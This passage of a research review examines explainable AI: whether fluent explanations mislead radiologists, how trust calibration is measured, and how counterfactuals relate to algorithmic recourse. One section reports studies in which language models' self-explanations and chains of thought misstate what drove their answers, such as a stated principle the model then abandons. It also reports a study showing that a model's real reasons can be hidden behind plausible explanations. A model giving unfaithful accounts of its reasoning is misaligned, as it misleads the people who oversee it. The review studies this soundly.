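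The study shows that someone who wants to hide a model's reasons can do so with a readable and apparently accurate explanation. It doesn't show how often ordinary methods produce such explanations by accident. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six students are too few to establish that this solves the problem, but the result suggests that readers can recover some of the missing information if they can choose what to ask.

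### Fluent text and overreliance in radiology

Written explanations are often the easiest kind to understand, but doctors and medical students in one study relied on them too much. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 participants each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. Each participant saw a quarter of the X-rays with a written explanation, a quarter with a heatmap, a quarter with both and a quarter with the advice alone.

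Participants rated the written explanations highest on all five qualities in the questionnaire and ranked heatmaps below having no explanation. On average, they thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, although the accuracy was the same.

Their decisions did not justify this preference. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were right less often than people with heatmaps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). The worst explanations contained many true statements about the X-ray but supported a wrong finding. With these, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

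Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was about the patient, not whether it reflected how the AI reached its conclusion, so the study did not measure fidelity. It shows that people can find an explanation clear and helpful while it makes them worse at noticing errors. The researchers suggest that confident or human-sounding language may be responsible, but they did not vary the tone separately from the content.

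Designers who aim only for clarity can widen the gap between understandability and fidelity. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations around the cues those people used, such as coherence and personal detail. The written explanations had advantages over highlighted words in understandability and trust, but the questionnaire's six qualities did not include fidelity. People may have found the explanations clear because they matched what they already believed about fake reviews, whether or not the classifier used those cues.

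Explanations can also be both clearly written and faithful. When Kim and colleagues checked a language model's claims about the Crafter-playing programs, fidelity rose substantially, while fluency fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 and informativeness stayed at 0.90. The unchecked explanations were far less faithful than explanations of that length can be, so the trade-off between fidelity and brevity did not yet apply to them.

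### Reasons that language models give for their own answers

Large language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these are usually easy to read. Many models also write out a chain of thought, working through the problem before giving the final answer. Neither text necessarily records the computation that produced the answer. As *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features added to the input could distort a model's chain of thought, and Madsen and colleagues found in 2024 that models' self-explanations had low fidelity.

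Later work found the problem without such planted biases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that a model could give the same answer to two opposite questions about a pair of locations, with plausible reasoning both times, even though at least one answer had to be wrong. The order of the locations seems to have influenced the model, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

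Such examples prove that stated reasons can be unfaithful, but not that they are usually uninformative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such reasons help with forward simulation in 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second language model then predicted, once without the explanation and once with it, how the first would answer a similar question in which at most two facts differed.

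The researchers expressed the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that the models' own explanations contained some information about the models that an outsider could not easily infer.

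Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models answered incorrectly when given them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle, though easy to understand, led to the wrong prediction.

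Some evidence suggests that fidelity and plausibility improve together as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own prediction changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people considered important. However, larger models may get better at both for separate reasons, so an individual explanation that looks sensible is not necessarily more faithful. The trend with size is also uncertain, since Mayne and colleagues found a clear one in the Qwen 3 family but none among the proprietary models.

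Researchers disagree about whether such tests measure fidelity at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models, partly because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so a mismatch between an explanation and the next answer may be due to chance. This could affect the results of Mayne and colleagues, who took only one answer from each model for each input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and describes their validity as an open problem.

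The tests all show that a model's stated reasons can help predict its behaviour without being a complete or reliable account of it. The unreliable cases matter most for oversight, and a reader who saw only GPT-5.2's first answer would have had no reason to suspect that later answers would depart from its principle.

### Whether readers notice

Mayne and colleagues used language models to make the predictions, so their results don't show what people would learn from the same explanations. The curve experiment gives some indication of how well people can tell when an explanation hasn't helped them. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, participants predicted little better than chance, but 40% and 37%, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted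 only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only weakly to moderately.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentence in a model's chain of thought influenced a later one. They had two models solve simple arithmetic problems, then removed individual sentences from the reasoning to see which removals changed a later sentence. Then 80 people with university degrees tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

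One of their examples shows why the task is so hard. The problem is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began planning what to find first instead of stating the distance. A reader would pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question.

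This result depends on a particular meaning of influence. Removing a sentence can change what the model writes next without changing its answer, and a sentence can contain important information but be replaceable because the same information appears elsewhere. Deletion tests of feature attributions have the same weakness. The participants may therefore have understood the arithmetic and the argument, but they could not infer from the text how the model used it. When a chain of thought reads like a person's reasoning, they have little warning of the difference.

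## Does understanding a model lead people to trust it in the right cases?

A loan officer who knows the lender's rule can predict all its outputs but may still not know which refused applicants would have repaid. Trust calibration depends on knowing when outputs are wrong, so it could stay poor however well people understand a model. But an officer who knows which features a model uses may notice when it has used the wrong ones. Several experiments have measured both understanding and trust, most of them with counterfactual explanations.

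### Measuring trust calibration

Researchers measure calibration by comparing what people do when the model is right with what they do when it is wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, calls frequent agreement with wrong advice overtrust and infrequent agreement with right advice undertrust. Discernment combines the two:

discernment = P(follows the model | model right) − P(follows the model | model wrong)

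Some experiments also ask people for an answer before showing them the model's advice. Researchers can then count switches, cases where someone disagreed with the model at first but then adopted its answer. Counting switches leaves out agreement that has nothing to do with trust, such as when a loan officer would have approved the loan anyway.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model is right about 75 of them. Before seeing the model's advice, the officer reaches the same answer as the model on 50 of the 75 cases it gets right and 5 of the 25 it gets wrong. The officer never changes an answer that matches the model's. These invented results compare the officer's decisions with no explanation and with each of two explanations.

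| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (75 cases) | 60 | 69 | 63 |
| Follows wrong advice (25 cases) | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Undertrust | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| Overtrust | 40% | 60% | 28% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 40 | 32 | 56 |
| Switches to right advice (25 chances) | 40% | 76% | 52% |
| Switches to wrong advice (20 chances) | 25% | 50% | 10% |

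Explanation A persuades the officer to follow the model in 84 cases instead of 70. The officer would probably also report trusting the model more, but discernment falls. With explanation B, the officer still follows the model in 70 cases, but the model is right in more of them. Counting how often the officer follows the model probably wouldn't reveal this improvement, and neither would a trust rating.

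Switching rates and discernment can also lead to different conclusions. With explanation A, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 15 points to 26, which looks like better calibration. But the officer initially disagreed with 80% of the wrong advice and only a third of the right advice, so a general increase in switching affected a larger share of the wrong advice.

According to the survey, about half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or a placebo found that explanations increased trust. An increase is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before. Many studies also measure trust only with a questionnaire, but the survey reports that stated trust often correlates only weakly with behaviour, and that some people say they trust a model but don't follow its suggestions.

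*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) describes two experiments in which counterfactuals about the model's confidence improved both understanding and trust. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) tests the same kind of explanation, measuring understanding with a prediction task and trust with a rating scale. Explaining confidence could plausibly help calibration, because people could rely less on the model when its confidence was low, but a higher trust rating doesn't show whether they did.

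### Understanding and calibration in the same experiment

Wang and Yin tested their three desiderata (understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty, and trust calibration) in two randomised experiments. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main kind of tree in an area was spruce or fir. They wanted one familiar subject and one unfamiliar one, and 83% of people in a pilot study said they knew more about recidivism.

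Each participant judged 32 cases, including some where the model was confident and some where it was not. They made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final prediction. One group in each experiment saw no explanations. The other four groups saw one of the following:

- feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each feature overall
- feature contribution, a feature attribution for the particular prediction
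- the most similar known cases
- counterfactuals

At the end, participants answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they thought they understood it.

On the recidivism task, feature contribution met more of the three desiderata than the other explanations. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration, although researchers often consider them similar to how people explain decisions to each other. On the forest cover task, many of the explanations met none of the desiderata.

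The 2022 survey partly supports a common summary of this work, that counterfactuals improved understanding but left calibration unchanged. It lists counterfactuals among the explanations that increased both tested and self-rated understanding in Wang and Yin's study. But it does not report the two tasks separately, and since many explanations had no benefit on the forest cover task, understanding may have improved only on the recidivism task.

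The claim about calibration is also too strong. The survey describes the effect of counterfactuals on appropriate trust as inconclusive, which does not show that calibration stayed the same. Feature contribution did not do much better on this measure, since the survey reports minimal evidence that feature-based explanations improved appropriate trust.

The experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people for recidivism and 112 for forest cover. A comparison between two groups in the same task then has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 0.32 standard deviations for recidivism or 0.37 for forest cover, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise those thresholds. Measurements of overtrust are also noisy because they use only the model's errors. If a model is right 75% of the time, each person sees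 wrong advice in only 8 of the 32 cases.

*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Wang and Yin, 2022) adds a third experiment, which compares models at two levels of complexity. Even when the model was complex, feature contribution met more of the desiderata on the familiar task, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on the model being simple enough for people to work out for themselves.

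*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations. Its 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive legally, based on five features such as body weight and units of alcohol. In 40 practice cases, participants predicted the app's answer and then saw it. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that drinking 3 units rather than 4 would have kept John within the limit. A second group saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the result. All three groups then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without help.

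| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Better understanding did not consistently come with more trust. The group given causal explanations ranked second in prediction accuracy but last in trust. The group given counterfactual explanations reported much higher trust than the causal group (p < 0.001), but its predictions were not significantly better (p = 0.245). The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by slightly under two cases in 40, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.101).

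Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that counterfactuals did not create inappropriate trust. Their experiment can't really test this, because the app's answer always counted as correct, so participants never had wrong advice to reject. They also describe an earlier study in which an app recommended insulin doses and was sometimes wrong. People who saw rules contrasting the recommendation with an alternative reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw no explanations. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

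### Noticing the model's errors

Some studies have found that counterfactuals help people deal with a model's errors. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 people to each rate 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendants' files, a second also saw a model's risk score, and four more saw the score with an explanation.

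Two of those four groups saw three altered versions of each defendant's file that would have changed the model's score from high risk to low or the reverse. *Diverse* counterfactuals could change any of the model's six features, while *selective* ones could change only age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge. The other two groups saw feature attributions, either for all the features or only for the strongest one in each direction.

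The researchers calculated how much the model influenced each rating:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the participant's rating, b is the average rating from people who did not see the model's score, and r is the model's score. If people who did not see the score rate a defendant 4 on average, the model's score is 8 and the participant's rating is 6, the influence is 0.5.

Participants saw different defendants, so the model's accuracy and fairness varied from participant to participant. The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often the model wrongly rated black and white defendants as high risk. They then tested whether participants' opinions of the model, and its influence on them, matched the accuracy and fairness they had encountered. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant association in the right direction.

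| Explanation shown with the score | Judged accuracy | Adjusted to accuracy | Judged fairness | Adjusted to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | no | no |
| Diverse counterfactuals | yes | yes | no | no |
| Selective counterfactuals | no | yes | no | no |
| Complete feature attribution | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strongest features only | no | yes | no | no |

All five groups adjusted to the model's accuracy, so people did not need an explanation to do this. Four groups did so even though their stated opinions of its accuracy did not match what they had encountered. Participants never learned during the procedure whether a defendant had reoffended, so they probably relied on whether the score looked plausible given the file. This adjustment is weaker than trust calibration as defined here, because people who give more weight to a model that is accurate overall may also give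 more weight to its mistakes.

The researchers came closer to testing calibration by looking only at the defendants the model got wrong. On these cases, only the group shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than the group shown the score without an explanation (p < 0.05). This is evidence that counterfactuals can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the group may have relied on the model less overall.

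Ibrahim and colleagues scored ratings by subtracting the average squared error from 1, so a perfect result is 1. The model alone got 0.80, people shown its score without an explanation got 0.76, and people shown diverse counterfactuals got 0.75. If the people shown counterfactuals did better when the model was wrong but no better overall, they probably did slightly worse when it was right.

Some of the positive results could be due to chance. The researchers also tested whether participants could judge their own performance, and found no significant association in any group. That makes 20 tests of these abilities, not counting the adjustment to accuracy, and two were significant. Chance alone would produce about one on average. The finding that only complete feature attribution helped people judge fairness, for example, needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose an explanation.

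*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) provides further evidence for counterfactuals from a smaller experiment, in which seven therapists and ten laypeople made clinical assessments with an AI's help. Participants relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions when they had counterfactuals than when they had feature importance explanations, although the counterfactuals took more mental effort and participants rated them lower. The experiment was too small to estimate the benefit precisely. But it measured reliance on wrong advice directly, which makes it more relevant to calibration than a larger study that only asked people how much they trusted the AI.

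### When people choose the model more often

People may rely on a model more after seeing explanations without getting better at choosing when to rely on it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. They compared no explanation, feature importance and two kinds of counterfactual. A *point* counterfactual gives one altered set of features for which the model would predict a price 50,000 lower. An *interval* counterfactual gives a range for each feature, which describes a whole region of houses for which the prediction would be that low.

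The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's predicted price and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then received feedback and any explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a gift card.

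In the third stage, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group (p < 0.01). The point counterfactual and feature importance groups did not. The effect disappeared for the half of the houses that had three of their ten features hidden, where all groups chose the AI more than half of the time.

The interval group relied on the AI more, but the experiment does not show that understanding caused this. Röber and colleagues count the group's smaller price errors in the first stage as evidence of understanding, but participants could see the AI's prediction at that point and may have improved by staying closer to it. In the second stage, which tested whether participants could predict the AI's output (forward simulation), no group did significantly better than the control group. The experiment also does not show that intervals are better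 than points, since the differences between the types of explanation were not significant.

The extra reliance may still have been useful. Participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they chose the AI, so many may have trusted it too little. But calibrated trust would mean choosing the AI more often for the houses where its estimate was closer to the true price than their own. If the AI is closer for 20 of 30 houses, someone who chooses it for 25 random houses instead of 15 will probably make smaller errors, but will be no better at recognizing when it is wrong. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed to vary the AI's accuracy to learn whether the trust was justified.

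### Expectations and experience

If explanations don't calibrate trust reliably, warnings about a model's limitations or experience of using it might do better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested both with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions. Every image came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the AI, and a heatmap.

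All participants had the same kinds of explanation, but each of five groups had a different introduction. One group saw no examples of the AI's output, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and one saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's output a lot. The researchers also divided the participants among five sets of images, and the AI's accuracy differed between sets.

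They measured calibration as the distance between a participant's trust and the AI's performance. For example, if someone's average trust is 0.70 and the AI is right on 12 of 15 images (0.80), the distance is 0.10. Calibration differs from discernment because someone who gives every image the same trust rating can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six performance figures, such as accuracy and the share of melanomas the AI detected. Relative to showing no examples, the warning about limitations significantly changed the calibration of ratings for individual images on three of the six figures. It did not reliably change the calibration of trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI made no difference.

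The set of images explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for these ratings, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI performed, but their measure would differ between sets even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated their trust at 0.70, the distance between trust and accuracy would be zero when the AI was 70% accurate and 0.20 when it was 90% accurate. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence of whether participants noticed, and the set of images explained only 6.4% of the variation in them.

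Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 images, but they could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time, so the question remains open. Participants had little opportunity to learn because they never found out which lesions were melanomas. An experiment that revealed the diagnosis after each image would be a fairer test of whether experience improves calibration.

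The ratings may not have measured trust separately from other judgements. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, and correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. People may have given the same general impression three times, as in the studies of explanation quality discussed earlier.

### Why understanding may not be enough

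A counterfactual shows where a model's decision changes, but not whether that is the right place. Suppose two towns use the same lending model. In the first, most applicants refused with an income of 36 would have defaulted, while in the second, most would have repaid. The explanation "If your income had been 40, the model would have approved your application" is equally true and equally easy for a loan officer to understand in both towns. But the officer should usually follow these refusals in the first town and overrule them in the second.

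Counterfactuals can still help people calibrate their trust, because they can show how close a case is to the decision boundary. If models make more mistakes near the boundary, people should be more sceptical when a small change would reverse the output. One participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study reasoned this way and usually lowered the risk rating of defendants who were close to the age at which the model would have rated them lower. Other counterfactuals in the study gave little help of this kind. They came from a random search for varied alternatives, and one participant began to ignore them because they involved very high numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. Another complained that they explained how the model's output could have been different but not why it produced the output it did.

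Domain knowledge can supply what the explanation leaves out. The lender's model approved applicant B, whose income is only 30, because B's account is 20 years old. An officer who knows that people with old accounts and low incomes often default has a reason to overrule this approval, while an officer who doesn't know this may understand the rule just as well but has no reason to question it. This fits Wang and Yin's finding that explanations helped more with recidivism than with forest cover. However, the two tasks differed in other ways besides familiarity, and the recidivism experiment had more participants, which made effects easier to detect.

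*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had people think aloud while making decisions with an AI. When they overruled it, they relied on intuitions about the likely outcome, the features and the limitations of AI. These intuitions did not guarantee better decisions, since feature-based explanations did not improve participants' results. People can also rely on general beliefs about AI instead of paying attention to the particular model. One participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study assumed that the algorithm would be racist and tended to lower its scores for African-American defendants. Participants in every group reduced the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones, but no group adjusted to the fairness of the scores it saw.

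An explanation is more likely to help when it contains a clue the reader can check against the case. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested this with 501 people who used an AI's advice on picking mushrooms. They saw heatmaps, similar examples or concepts the network had detected in the image. Similar examples improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. Two equally understandable explanations from the same method could therefore differ greatly in how well they helped people trust the AI in the right cases.

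Mental effort is another possible reason for the mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people consider several possibilities when they hear a counterfactual but only one when they hear a cause. Considering several possibilities takes effort, so busy people may skip counterfactuals. But the effort could also make those who do read them examine the advice more critically, which would fit Lee's finding that counterfactuals were more demanding but reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

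Whether participants answer before seeing the model's advice may also affect how much explanations help. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer first. Wang and Yin required this of everyone, including the control group, so there may have been less overreliance for counterfactuals to reduce. Ibrahim and colleagues showed participants the model's score before they gave any answer, and diverse counterfactuals did help with the model's errors. Researchers could test this idea by randomly varying both whether people answer first and whether they see counterfactuals.

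## Does an explanation that people understand tell them what to do?

A refused applicant, a loan officer and the engineer who maintains the lender's model could all understand the same explanation but need to do different things with it. The applicant wants to get the loan or contest the refusal. The officer has to decide whether to overrule the model, and the engineer has to change how the model behaves.

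Most research on actionability concerns the applicant, and much of it assumes that the right explanation is a counterfactual, such as "If your income had been 40, the model would have approved your application." This explanation is true, short and easy to understand, but it describes a different version of the applicant's file and leaves out how the applicant could raise their income.

### From a counterfactual to a plan

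Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger, and others look small in the data but may take years of effort. Methods for finding recourse therefore mark some features as fixed and look for the change that takes the least effort rather than the smallest one. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe the subtler problem that changing one feature often changes others.

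Their example has two features. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves people if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

The applicant's total is 200,000. The two counterfactuals that change a single feature make up the difference by raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. A salary rise of d then adds 0.3d to the balance, so the total goes up by d + 5 × 0.3d = 2.5d, and a rise of $10,000 is enough.

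| Plan | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Raise the salary alone | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise the balance alone | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise the salary and save 30% of the rise | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Someone who took the first counterfactual as advice would aim for a rise two and a half times as large as they needed. Side effects can also make the advice fail. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example, with an income of 36 and debt of 8, finds a job that pays 40 but has to borrow 3 for a car to get to work. The counterfactual was true for a debt of 8, but their debt is now 11, which is over the limit, so the model refuses them again.

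Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the file it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. Someone who is told to raise their credit score still has to find out what to do to raise it.

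An alternative to acting directly on a counterfactual is to search for the set of actions that would change the decision with the least effort. This method calculates the consequences of each action with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. In a test on German credit data, the counterfactual method recommended that a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 wait six years, while the causal method recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 people, actions taken straight from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with one kind of model and 65% more with another. Effort here is the sum of the changes relative to each feature's range, so it doesn't measure how hard real people would find the changes.

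Someone also has to supply the causal model. If the applicant in the salary example spent the whole $10,000 rise, their total would reach only 210,000. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that uses only information about which features affect which, and finds advice that works with high probability.

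### Approval without improvement

Even advice that gets a loan approved may leave the applicant no more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's output, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In its example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Because the model relies on symptoms, a counterfactual might recommend that a visitor with a cough take cough drops. The visitor could then get in but would be just as infectious.

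König and colleagues would recommend an action a only if it makes the good outcome probable enough:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after a | what is known about the person)

Here Y = 1 means the good outcome, such as not being infected. Their method picks the action that takes the least effort among those for which γ reaches a chosen target, such as 0.9. Vaccination might qualify, but cough drops never do, because they only affect symptoms, and symptoms don't cause infection. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the method led to both improvement and acceptance, provided the causal knowledge was correct.

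An applicant may care only about getting the loan, not about becoming more creditworthy, but König and colleagues argue that acceptance without improvement is unreliable. If a lender promises to approve people who have only made themselves look more creditworthy, it commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, it can update its model and reject them despite their effort. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

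Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when many people follow such advice. Suppose a lender's model treats having several credit cards as a sign of reliability, and the lender tells refused applicants to get more. The new cards don't make anyone more likely to repay. Once the lender retrains the model on these applicants, credit cards will count for less, and the old advice may stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls recourse performatively valid if people who act on it still get the result they wanted from the best model for the changed population.

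Avasarala and colleagues analyse a lender that repeatedly gives advice, observes how people change and retrains a linear model. They prove that retraining eventually stops changing the model if people respond weakly enough to the advice. The guarantee doesn't cover stronger responses. In tests on real and partly synthetic credit data, models that accounted for the causal effects of people's actions gave people less reason to change features that don't affect repayment.

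Readers may not notice the difference between acceptance and improvement. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about an AI. A second learned that an AI had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also saw a counterfactual for each factor, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom as a way to earn more.

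People who had seen counterfactuals were more likely to treat the factors as real causes of salary. Buying a plant would have been good advice for changing the AI's prediction, but Tom wanted to change his salary. People's beliefs may have shifted partly for good reason, because a correlation is weak evidence of a cause and only the third group learned whether each factor was linked to a higher or lower salary. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. This reduced the effect, so lenders could plausibly make counterfactuals less misleading by adding a sentence that says the same.

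### Why advice sometimes has to jump

Two nearly identical applicants would probably expect nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, giving them such advice is impossible if the advice also has to work.

An explanation here is a list of numbers, one per feature, that shows which way to change each one. This covers feature attributions and also counterfactuals, since the difference between the counterfactual and the person's actual file is such a list. An explanation method is *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a change that would satisfy the person whenever one is within reach. It is *robust* if the explanation is a continuous function of the file, so that a tiny change in the file never makes the explanation jump.

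Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to 10 thousand and large ones of at least 20 thousand, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6 thousand. The explanation is then a single number, negative for "ask for less" and positive for "ask for more".

| Amount requested | Changes that lead to approval | Sign of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | ask for 3 less | negative |
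| 15 | ask for 5 less or 5 more | either |
| 17 | ask for 3 more | positive |

If the number changes smoothly as the amount rises from 13 to 17, it has to pass through zero. An applicant whose explanation is zero would take it as advice to change nothing, and the lender would refuse them again, although everyone in this range could have got a loan. The number can avoid zero only by jumping from "less" to "more", so that two people whose requests differ by a few pounds get opposite advice.

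The theorem states that for any reasonable definition of a satisfied user, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. Even a model as simple as f(x) = x² causes the problem for someone who wants to raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues found an example in automated checks of profile pictures, where a model rejected portraits with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP and two other methods produced flat heatmaps that gave no useful direction, although darkening the background would have been enough for the model to accept it.

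Some models avoid this problem. Suppose the aim is approval and people can change any feature. The nearest counterfactual is then both recourse sensitive and robust if the approved cases form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two approved cases is also approved. Linear models meet this condition, but the lender's model in the earlier example does not. It approves applicant A, with an income of 50 and a 4-year-old account, and applicant B, with an income of 30 and a 20-year-old account. But it refuses an applicant 60% of the way from A to B, with an income of 38 and a 13.6-year-old account.

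Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse, because the advice is meant to help people get a better decision. They also suggest avoiding the conflict by giving people all the options instead of one. The applicant who asked for 15 would then learn they could ask for 5 less or 5 more, and over most of the range, small changes in the request would change the list only gradually.

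### Do counterfactuals lead to better plans?

People may also need several options because the model doesn't know their circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Each student had a rating of 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills and could take up to four courses over three semesters. Each course added a star. Participants had to choose courses that would get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction.

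The researchers compared counterfactuals, which showed skill ratings that would have led to acceptance, with reason codes, which listed only the three most important skills in order. Reason codes are much like the principal reasons that US lenders have to give. The model that made the decisions did not take the course timetable into account. In the first experiment, half of the timetables let students complete the courses needed for the counterfactual's ratings in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have taken two.

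The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of feature attributions, and the third replaced it with two counterfactuals side by side. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the explanation named on the left and the second is for reason codes. The numbers of semesters are averages over successful plans only.

| Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters when it did not | People who preferred it to reason codes |
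|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Feature attributions | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

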